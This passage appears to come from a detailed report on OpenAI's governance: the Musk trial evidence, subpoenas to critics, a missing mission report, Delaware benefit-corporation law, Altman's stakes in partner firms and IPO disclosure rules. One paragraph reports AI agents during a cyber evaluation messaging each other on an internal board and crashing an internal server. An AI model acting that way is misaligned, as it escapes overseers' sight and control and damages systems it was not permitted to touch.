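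If Musk appeals, the judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own findings, because an advisory jury's verdict technically carries no weight with a higher court, according to a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). OpenAI could also ask the judges to uphold the result on the ground that Musk never had standing to sue. If they agreed, their ruling might set a precedent against lawsuits by other donors.

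### What discovery made public

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. This process, called discovery, forced OpenAI to disclose more about its early governance than its tax returns or public statements had. Most of the following evidence comes from the January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw:

| Evidence | What it showed |
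|---|---|
| Brockman's private notes, 2017 | He wanted a for-profit company while he and Altman were assuring Musk that they would keep the non-profit |
| Email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 2018 | He wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans |
| Testimony on OpenAI's behalf about the 2019 reorganisation | The charity transferred "substantially all" its intellectual property and all its employees to the for-profit arm, whose profit cap was above $250 billion |
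| Microsoft's investment agreements, 2019 to 2023 | Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion and at least $60 billion on the next $10 billion |
| Notes of a Microsoft executives' meeting, 2020 | Someone said "we are effectively owning", apparently referring to OpenAI |
| Restructuring plan that Altman shared with Microsoft, February 2022 | One aim was to remove the non-profit from formal control |
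| Brockman's trial testimony, 2026 | His stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion |

The figure for Brockman's stake comes from AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The 2022 plan is probably the most important of these documents. It proposed removing the non-profit from control to reduce "private benefit risk", which seems to refer to the tax rule that a charity may not serve private interests. OpenAI did not publish a plan of this kind until December 2024. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that non-profit control was the first of OpenAI's safeguards. This was accurate, since the 2022 plan had not gone ahead, but he did not indicate to lawmakers that OpenAI's leaders had considered ending that control.

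The court record also revealed some of the financial terms. Press reports had said that Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its first investment, but the agreement allowed 20 times. The charity would share in the remaining profits only after the cap of more than $250 billion was met. Campaigners had complained that nobody could judge what the charity gave up in the recapitalization without knowing the old caps. The court record helps them a little, but it is still not enough for a full valuation.

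Brockman's notes are the most embarrassing exhibit. In November 2017 he wrote that if OpenAI became a "b-corp" (a type of company with a social purpose) three months after professing commitment to the non-profit, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting without him. OpenAI complained that Musk had quoted the notes out of context. The notes need more caution because private notes often record passing thoughts, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until 2019. The judge held only that a jury could read them as evidence of an intention to deceive.

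Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave the fullest account of the 2023 crisis. Musk's lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025, and much of the transcript became public the next month. Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic after the dismissal.

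Sutskever's testimony gives examples that the board's November 2023 statement left out, but it also supports some criticism of the old board. He said much of his information came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and admitted he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. Toner has disputed his account of her part in the merger talks. She and Tasha McCauley also testified to the jury about the dismissal, AP reported.

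The trial therefore made public the testimony of several people involved in the crisis, but the law firm's review of the crisis remained private. Outsiders now have conflicting accounts and no investigator's judgment about which to believe.

### Protective orders, sealing and the cost of a lawsuit

Most of what a company hands over in discovery never becomes public. Early in a case, a judge usually issues a protective order that lets each side mark documents as confidential and limits who may read them. The order may allow only the lawyers to read the most sensitive documents. Musk could use OpenAI's confidential material in his case, but he had no right to post it online.

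A document is more likely to become public once a lawyer files it in court. In the federal courts of the western states, a party that wants to hide evidence attached to a major motion must show "compelling reasons", under *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006). A trade secret whose release would cause harm can meet that test, but embarrassment alone should not. The party can ask the judge to seal all or part of a document. OpenAI redacted parts of its motion for summary judgment.

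Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' joint sealing request in January 2026. She said that much of the material was irrelevant to the motions before her, and that she would reconsider sealing if the documents became trial exhibits. The trial was more open. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's notice *Musk v. Altman trial*, anyone could listen to live audio from 4 May, though the court banned recording.

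Few donors could have afforded to take a case this far. Musk's legal costs are not public, but the nearest comparison is a lawsuit against Princeton University. The Robertson family gave Princeton $35 million in 1961 to prepare students for government careers, and their heirs sued in 2002 over how the university had used it. The 2008 settlement included $40 million for the family's legal costs. Someone who had given OpenAI $1,000 would be unwise to bring such a case, even with perfect evidence.

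A plaintiff who can afford such a lawsuit may also have other motives. Musk owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Discovery produced texts, listed by Gold and Delouya, in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed buying OpenAI together. Musk's lawyers looked for documents to help him win, rather than to explain OpenAI's governance to the public. He can also settle without the public's consent. In July 2026 the judge sent the whole dispute to mediation, which is confidential, so the second half of the lawsuit may end without another trial or any more evidence becoming public.

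### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI also used discovery, both against Musk and against its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven groups, according to NBC News, including Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home. According to The Decoder, OpenAI used the subpoena to request information about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, along with Calvin's communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI transparency bill that Encode had helped to draft.

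Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said he would have answered a simple question about Musk's money. He suspected OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general made their decision.

Jason Kwon, who had defended the subpoenas as part of the Musk litigation, denied this. He said that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

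Kwon's explanation justifies some of the demands better than others. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, so it was reasonable to ask whether he was paying for it. Its emails with lawmakers about a transparency bill were much less relevant to whether Musk's donations created a trust. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

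A group that receives an excessive subpoena can object, and a judge can narrow or cancel it. But the group may need a lawyer, and even a successful objection takes money and staff time. The expense is trivial for OpenAI but can be serious for an organisation with a few employees.

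## The yearly public report on the mission

In its agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI promised to report publicly, at least once a year, on OpenAI Group's progress toward its mission. The agreements' first year ended in late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by late November, although the wording is loose enough for it to argue that the report isn't late.

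### Delaware's default rule

Without that promise, OpenAI would owe the public no such report. Section 366 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must explain how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. It has four compulsory parts:

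- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- factual information based on those standards;
- an assessment of how well the company met the objectives.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so it can pick ones the company is likely to meet. The statute does not require an outside standard, an audit or publication, but a company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can.

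OpenAI Group has its headquarters in California but is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's reporting rule applies. That rule is weaker than the law in many other states, including California, where benefit corporations must report every year against a third party's standard and post the result online. Press accounts sometimes describe a stricter rule than Delaware's. Mint, for example, wrote in an article on OpenAI's mission statement that a PBC "must issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public", which is roughly the law in those other states. Mint correctly reported that the board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

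Under the default rule, OpenAI Group could have waited until October 2027 and then sent a statement only to its stockholders.

### What clause 17 adds

Clause 17 of the California agreement, a single sentence, requires "fully public reports at least annually" that "demonstrate" OpenAI Group's progress toward its mission. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Delaware's statement has a matching condition.

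| | Section 366 | Clause 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every two years | At least yearly |
| Recipients | Stockholders | The public |
| Required contents | Objectives, standards, facts and an assessment | Progress toward the mission |
| Effects on people outside the company | Required | Not mentioned |
| Outside standard or audit | Only if the certificate or bylaws require it | None |

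The public therefore gets a report twice as often as stockholders must get a statement, but with fewer guarantees about its contents. OpenAI could meet both duties with one document. If it writes two, the public report might contain less information than the stockholder statement.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and there is no accepted measure of progress towards it. OpenAI could count ChatGPT's users, list some scientific discoveries and call the result progress. Clause 17 also does not mention setbacks. Bonta could argue that favourable evidence alone doesn't "demonstrate" progress, but a judge would have no list of required contents to check the report against.

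Clause 17 also makes the company, not the charity that supervises it, responsible for the report. The Foundation's directors don't have to contribute to the report, approve it or comment on it. Clause 18 is broader. In the text published by the California Department of Justice, OpenAI promises Bonta's office information about its "operations" as well as its progress. OpenAI could therefore tell Bonta about a failure of oversight but leave it out of the public report.

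### Whether the first report is late

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that no report had appeared and expected the first one soon, since the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. Press coverage up to late November doesn't seem to mention one. OpenAI could have posted a report unnoticed, but this is unlikely because campaigners were waiting for it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the delay, if it considers this a delay.

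OpenAI can argue that its report is not late. Clause 14, on the second independent director, sets a deadline of "within one year of the Recapitalization". Clause 17 has no such phrase, which suggests that the two sides knew how to set a deadline and didn't set one here. OpenAI could say that "annually" means once in each calendar year, which would give it until 31 December 2026. It could also say that it will report after each financial year, as companies usually do, and publish in spring 2027. The second reading is hard to defend, because the public would go about a year and a half without a report after OpenAI promised at least one a year.

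Bonta could settle the question in private, by asking for the report or by agreeing to a later date.

Legal action might explain some of OpenAI's caution, since anything it published about its safety decisions could become evidence. It had been answering an investigative subpoena since September, and California sued it in November over its testing of dangerous models. This is a reason to word some passages carefully, but not a good reason to publish nothing. OpenAI's planned stock listing is a weaker excuse, since Anthropic published a report of this kind in the same month as its prospectus.

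Critics have published their own assessments. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which marked the agreement's first anniversary, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. A company's own progress report might well omit these changes or present them as a reorganisation. Clause 17 does not make clear whether OpenAI has to mention them.

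### What the campaigners asked OpenAI to report

Five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, signed the September update. They found that much of the information needed to judge the Foundation's oversight was not public, and asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in its first report:

1. Which decisions OpenAI treats as "safety and security" decisions. OpenAI could answer by publishing the wording of the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right.
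2. When and how the committee has used its authority. The campaigners want to know whether it had a part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.
3. What money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the committee has, in figures that readers can compare from year to year.
4. How OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents, and what the committee did in response.
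5. How directors who sit on both boards deal with their conflicting duties, with actual cases, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.
6. Whether OpenAI still intends to keep its Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and how it has prepared to do so.
7. Whether the Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's directors, and the committee's contractual rights, would survive a stock listing.
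8. Which directors OpenAI Group considers independent, by what standard, and who sits on the three board committees that must consist of independent directors.

Some of these requests would take OpenAI almost no effort to meet. The contract already exists, and listed companies routinely publish the names of their independent directors and committee members. Figures on the committee's staff would be easy to compile and embarrassing only if they were very low. The agreement under which OpenAI Group supplies staff and resources to the Foundation is not public either.

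The fifth request is probably the least realistic. A director who described a real conflict between the mission and investors' returns would be giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue over the decision. The directors would probably describe their annual training instead and say they take their duties seriously. A count of the times directors had left the room because of a conflict would be less revealing, but a reader could check it against later testimony.

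Security does not explain OpenAI's silence about the Safety and Security Committee, because the date on which the committee heard about any part of the Hugging Face attack, if it ever did, would be of no use to a hacker. OpenAI has already disclosed many technical details of the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI researchers revealed that agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later.

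Clause 17 does not clearly entitle the public to answers on all eight topics. OpenAI could say that it promised a report on progress, and that its directors' independence and its committee's staffing are matters of governance instead. The campaigners reply that oversight by the non-profit is perhaps the most important way to keep the company to its mission, so readers cannot assess the mission without knowing about that oversight. This is a convincing reason to include the information in the report, but it is less convincing as a reading of the clause. The requests about safety incidents and the Charter's promise fit the wording best, because they concern what the company did or would do to make AGI safe.

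The campaigners also expect OpenAI to fill much of the report with the Foundation's charitable giving, the work it has been most willing to discuss. They note that the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year was less than 1% of a stake they valued at roughly $200 billion. The law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be about $10 billion on a stake of that size. That comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI's charity has reported as a public charity, which is exempt from the rule, and most of its wealth is in shares it cannot easily sell. In any case, the grants are the Foundation's work, and the report under Clause 17 is supposed to cover the progress of OpenAI Group, so a report made up mainly of grants would mostly cover the wrong subject.

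### Anthropic's report

Anthropic publishes a report even though no attorney general has asked for one. It is also a Delaware PBC, and its certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Section 366 requires only a report to stockholders every two years. But in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a 20-page document released by 21 October, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises to publish one every year.

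The report divides Anthropic's public benefit into five goals, which it calls pillars. Anthropic words each of them as something already achieved:

- **Safety:** the technical problems of AI safety are solved, so that developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
- **Industry practice:** AI developers everywhere work safely, and regulation enforces this.
- **Democracy:** democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
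- **Prosperity:** AI brings unprecedented economic growth, which lets everyone pursue a good life.
- **Shared benefits:** AI's benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere.

These are more definite than a promise to report "progress", and a reader can ask each year whether the world has moved closer to them. But most of them depend heavily on governments and other companies. Amodei acknowledges that in some areas Anthropic will succeed only by working with others. The company could reasonably say that it wasn't to blame if democracies lost their lead in AI, but it would also struggle to show that it deserved any credit if they kept it.

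Amodei's foreword relies on examples of what people have done with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The World Health Organization's Africa office used it to produce a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a job that previously took up to a day. Security teams used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These examples are evidence that Claude is useful, but they don't show whether Anthropic's directors put the public ahead of profit when the two conflicted, which is the harder part of a PBC's duty.

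The report's self-assessment includes some criticism. *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis's column for the trade site AVNetwork, quotes the safety chapter's admission that Anthropic's safeguards against attackers sometimes block legitimate researchers and defenders too, and that the review that exempts verified users from some restrictions can take weeks. Davis found the chapter's openness sobering. The shortcoming is real, but excessive caution is easier for a company to admit than a failure of oversight.

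The report's structure is less useful for learning how Anthropic is governed. None of the five pillars concerns who controls the company, and the table of contents lists no chapter on its board, voting rights or conflicts of interest. A governance failure, such as directors learning of a dangerous incident too late, would not fit naturally under any heading.

The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a feature that clause 17 lacks. The commentary takes up at most two of the report's 20 pages, and it can show readers where the trust, as a supervisor, disagrees with the company's own account. The trust is an imperfect critic because it can elect most of the directors responsible for the company's conduct, so a harsh verdict would reflect badly on its own choices.

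OpenAI could copy this idea without changing its agreements. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, already receives the same information as OpenAI Group's board. He could answer several of the campaigners' questions in a signed statement about the committee's work that year.

### Stockholders' right to sue

Section 365 of Delaware's law requires a PBC's directors to balance profit against other interests. Section 367 lets stockholders sue to enforce that duty only if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

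Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 2% holding was worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, probably qualifies too, having invested $41 billion according to Mint. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, might also qualify, since his stake of about $30 billion was roughly 3.5% of the company. An employee with shares worth $10 million would need about 1,700 colleagues with equal holdings to reach 2%. By November, a 2% holding was worth $25 billion because a new investment round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI單季營收首破100億美元 虧損率有收斂跡象*, a Chinese-language World Journal report that cites Bloomberg.

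Of these holders, the Foundation has the clearest duty to sue to protect the mission. But it has little need to sue, because it can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be suing themselves.

A stock listing would greatly reduce the shareholding needed to sue. The $2 million alternative is the lower one for any listed company worth more than $100 million. At a valuation of $852 billion, someone with about 0.0002% of OpenAI could go to court. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which a listing would cut the threshold from $28 billion to $2 million. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) warned that pressure for profits after the listing would test the company's commitment to the public. After a listing, a small charity or a few worried employees could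 buy or pool enough shares to challenge the directors under section 367, but so could investors who want higher returns.

Winning such a lawsuit would still be hard. Under section 365, directors who were well informed and had no personal stake in a decision breach their duty only if no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened, and must first ask the board to act or show why asking would be useless.

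OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, so they have no competing interests to balance. A stockholder who accused them of putting profit first in such a decision would be alleging a breach of the certificate. Section 367 restricts suits over how directors balance interests, so its 2% threshold arguably would not apply to that claim. No court seems to have decided the question.

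Section 367 doesn't cover a poor or missing report either, because it refers only to the balancing duty in section 365, and the duty to report is in section 366. A stockholder with a single share could therefore probably ask the Court of Chancery to make a PBC produce an overdue statement, though section 366 sets no penalty for being late. A judge could check that the statement had its four parts, but would hesitate to call the objectives too easy, since the statute lets the board choose them. But directors who knowingly give stockholders false information can be liable even when they aren't asking for a vote, as Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Malone v. Brincat* (1998).

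These rights concern the statement to stockholders, not the public mission report. OpenAI promised that report to the attorneys general, and stockholders are not parties to the promise. Stockholders could cite a missing report as evidence in a suit over the directors' duty to balance interests, but they probably couldn't compel OpenAI to publish it.

A stockholder who wants governance information may do better with section 220 of the same law. It lets stockholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected misconduct, inspect certain company records, including board minutes and the questionnaires directors complete about their independence. The company can usually require them to keep what they read confidential. At OpenAI, this right would cover the records of OpenAI Group's board, where stockholders might find the answer to the campaigners' question about independent directors.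 It would not cover the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee, because the committee belongs to the Foundation, which is a charity and has no stockholders.

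## Conflicts of interest and the disclosures a stock listing requires

The public learned the size of Sam Altman's outside interests from a court exhibit, not from the questionnaires that OpenAI Group's directors complete. On 12 May 2026, Elon Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, displayed a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, securities law would require it to disclose some of its dealings with these companies without a lawsuit.

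### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's partners

Three of Sam Altman's holdings made up nearly all of the total reported in *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. He held $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant; $633 million in the financial software company Stripe; and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. His stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was worth only $3.2 million.

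Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so his wealth depends more directly on some of its business partners than on OpenAI itself. A chief executive in that position has a motive to let his company overpay those partners, but no court has found that Altman did so.

Other directors have outside interests. Bret Taylor, the chair, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service software on AI models, including OpenAI's. Adam D'Angelo is chief executive of Quora, whose app Poe sells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals.

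### The Helion deals

Helion is the best-documented case. Altman testified that he was friends with its founders and first invested in 2015. He invested another $375 million in 2021, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the House Oversight Committee. He sat on Helion's board until March 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and vouched for the deal | The directors, from Altman |
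| 2024 | Helion signed an agreement to supply OpenAI with energy in future | The public, from press reports about the talks |
| April 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had proposed a roughly $500 million investment in Helion | The public, from the newspaper |
| May 2026 | Molo showed the court the value of Altman's stake | The public, from the trial |

Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign the agreement. OpenAI does not appear to have announced it.

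The reported investment would have involved a much larger conflict. Helion has no revenue, and private investors had valued it at $5.4 billion, which made Altman's $1.7 billion stake roughly 31% of the company. The proposal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, so OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of it. If Altman's share had stayed about the same, his stake would have risen to about $11 billion on paper, a gain of more than $9 billion. He could not easily have sold at that price, but investors and lenders often treat the latest price as a company's value.

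### Recusal and independent review

Taylor testified in court on 11 May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. The report also says that Altman recused himself from the recent talks between OpenAI and Helion.

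Delaware law partly supports this defence. A deal with a director's own company is generally safe from challenge if directors who have no stake in it know the relevant facts and approve it in good faith. There is also a practical case for allowing such deals, because Altman has invested so widely that a ban on dealing with his companies would deprive OpenAI of some useful suppliers, including suppliers of electricity, which it needs in enormous amounts.

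But recusal does not remove a chief executive's influence. Altman brought Helion to the board in 2022, and according to the Journal he also proposed the $500 million investment. The staff who had to assess it worked for him. Some were "unnerved" by the proposal and avoided a Slack channel about it because they worried their comments might end up in court. This is probably the best evidence against the board's defence, since independent directors depend on employees to tell them when a price looks too high. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would also be a poor substitute for Altman in such talks because, according to the House committee, he holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

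Altman also uses the word "recusal" loosely. His stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when Reddit listed in March 2024, and OpenAI agreed a content partnership with Reddit two months later. Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading those negotiations. Altman called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal", saying that the board was to approve the final terms and that "I had other people in the room with me". Recusal normally means staying out of both the negotiation and the decision, but by his own account he was in the room. Board approval is a real check, but it comes after the negotiators have settled most of the terms.

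Outsiders cannot judge the independent review either, because OpenAI never disclosed what the board's audit committee found about possible conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). Taylor has seen records that the critics have not, and he may be right. OpenAI could have supported him, without revealing any deal's price, by publishing the conflict policy it refused to give WIRED and a list of the deals from which Altman recused himself.

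### The requests from Congress and the states

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May. He asked for OpenAI's conflict policies, papers on the audit committee, and a briefing by 22 May from a senior legal officer who oversaw that committee's work. He said he was investigating whether people use non-profits' capital to inflate the value of companies in which the non-profits' executives hold shares. The Helion proposal partly fits that description, though the money would presumably have come from OpenAI's business and not from donations. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public. A new House takes office in January 2027, and its committee would have to take up the inquiry again.

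Four days after Comer's letter, ten state attorneys general wrote to Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Montana's Austin Knudsen led the group, which also included the attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, and asked the SEC to scrutinize anything OpenAI filed especially strictly.

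They also wanted assurance that OpenAI would publicly disclose its conflicts of interest, material relationships and transactions with executives. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) explains why they considered this urgent. State pension funds hold investments that track market indexes, so they would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once it joined those indexes, even if they distrusted Altman.

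The ten wrote on behalf of investors, and none of them has the authority over the OpenAI Foundation that Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings have. The SEC declined to comment, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law.

The two letters are weak evidence of wrongdoing because both relied on the Journal's reporting and neither included findings of its own. All ten attorneys general are Republicans, and Comer had supported Musk's work in government the year before. But a very different group, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, made a similar request in July. It asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks, according to a Fortune article by two coalition members, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026).

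Several states have also subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation separate from these letters. It concerns the safety of people who use ChatGPT (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

### The Helion investment under two sets of rules

If OpenAI Group had made the $500 million investment, the Foundation would probably not have had to report it on Schedule L of its Form 990, which generally leaves out the company's own deals. Even if the Foundation had been the buyer, it might not have had to report the investment, because a business normally counts as an insider's only if the charity's insiders and their families together own more than 35% of it, and Altman's stake seems to have been slightly smaller. Dealings with related companies do affect how many directors the charity can report as independent on Form 990, but the charity only has to give the number.

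The securities rules cover the deal because they apply to the company that sells shares to the public. That would be OpenAI Group, which runs the business and signs the contracts. Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for what prospectuses and annual reports must contain, requires a company to disclose any deal above $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, anyone with more than 5% of the voting shares, and their close relatives.

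| | Form 990 | Securities rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group |
| Usual threshold for a business deal | More than $100,000 in a year | More than $120,000 |
| Insiders' stake in the other company | More than 35% | Usually 10% or more |
| Deals still under discussion | Not covered | Covered if currently proposed |
| Value of the insider's own interest | Not required | Required |
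| How the organisation handles conflicts | A short description of how it monitors its policy | A description of how it approves such deals, and any that bypassed the process |

A first prospectus covers the current financial year and the three before it. If OpenAI listed in the first half of 2027, its prospectus would have to go back to 2024, when Helion signed its first agreement. If it listed in 2028 instead, 2024 would fall outside the period, though later payments under the agreement could still be covered.

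The rules also have a gap, because an insider's stake of less than 10% in another company does not normally count as a material interest, even if he is also a director of that company. Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras is far below 10%, so it would not oblige OpenAI to report its $10 billion deal with the company as a related-party transaction. Deals with Stripe would probably be exempt too, because Stripe is so valuable that $633 million is a very small share of it. OpenAI might have to report deals with only two or three of the nine companies on Molo's list.

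Stock exchanges also require the audit committee or another independent body of the board to review related-party deals, which would make OpenAI's voluntary review mandatory. A listed company must publish a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest, and disclose promptly if its board exempts a director or executive from it. OpenAI could no longer say that companies keep such rules internal. But the code would cover OpenAI Group, and the Foundation could still keep its own policy private.

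A prospectus can change how investors see a chief executive. In August 2019 the office-rental company WeWork disclosed that it leased buildings partly owned by its chief executive, Adam Neumann, and had paid a company he controlled $5.9 million for the trademark "We". Within seven weeks he had resigned as chief executive and WeWork had withdrawn its planned listing. Its heavy losses mattered at least as much as the conflicts, but many investors had not known about either in such detail.

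### OpenAI's confidential draft

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on Form S-1, according to ECNS's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). A company must register shares with the SEC before selling them to the public, and the main part of the registration statement is the prospectus. Under the confidential procedure, the SEC's staff comment on a draft and receive revised versions before any version becomes public. OpenAI made its announcement under Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it gives little more than the basic terms. Nothing in the announcement concerned the Foundation or Altman's investments.

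A company must publish its registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it presents the offering to investors, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's Push to Wall Street* (2026). If there is no roadshow, it must publish them at least 15 days before the date it wants the registration to take effect. The SEC normally releases its staff's comments and the company's answers some weeks after a review ends. These could show whether the staff pressed OpenAI about Altman's investments, as the ten attorneys general had asked. But if OpenAI abandons the listing before it files publicly, it can withdraw the draft, and the public may never see it.

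OpenAI was not in a hurry to list because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", it said in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market*. Its banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, were working towards a listing as early as that autumn. In September, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing while Altman warned about safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

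By 1 December OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Portuguese-language article that cites the Financial Times. Weaker investor interest than OpenAI expected in its latest private fundraising may also have become a reason for delay. In early December the Journal still described the listing only as "potential", in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. OpenAI does not seem to have published a registration statement, and it would probably have to do so by early June 2027 even to list at the very end of that month.

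### What a prospectus would reveal about the Foundation

The Foundation's special voting rights come from one Class N share. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose OpenAI Group's directors. They also say that the Class N share gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles of incorporation do not define.

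Anyone can order a company's certificate of incorporation from Delaware for a fee, so the wording of OpenAI Group's is already available. A prospectus would also explain the powers attached to the Class N share, and should make clear who besides the Foundation can remove a director. OpenAI would have to attach OpenAI Group's bylaws and important contracts. These would probably include the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, because SEC rules generally require a company to file any contract with a shareholder named in the prospectus unless the contract is immaterial. OpenAI could redact immaterial details that it treats as confidential, and the committee's minutes would stay private.

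The prospectus would also name the directors OpenAI Group considers independent and describe the kinds of relationships its board considered in making that judgment. This would answer the campaigners' question about Robin Vince and David Vélez, who run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Foundation's sole right to appoint directors would probably make OpenAI Group a "controlled company", as Anthropic is, and so exempt it from the requirement to have a majority of independent directors. All members of its audit committee would still have to be independent.

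OpenAI would have to warn investors about the main risks of investing under "risk factors". It would presumably say that the Foundation can stop a profitable release, that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, and that the attorneys general could go to court over the 2025 agreements. Aguilar and Bracy want it to add that a court could order OpenAI to give the Foundation more shares. They argue that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value in the recapitalization. They play down the analysis that Moelis did for Delaware, but the risk would remain even if Moelis had approved the price.

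Their claim that OpenAI's structure is unprecedented goes too far, because a charitable trust has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey, a listed company, for about a century. When the trust tried to sell Hershey in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general got a court order to stop it. The trust gave up the sale, and Hershey's shares fell by more than a tenth. OpenAI's investors would face a similar risk from two attorneys general.

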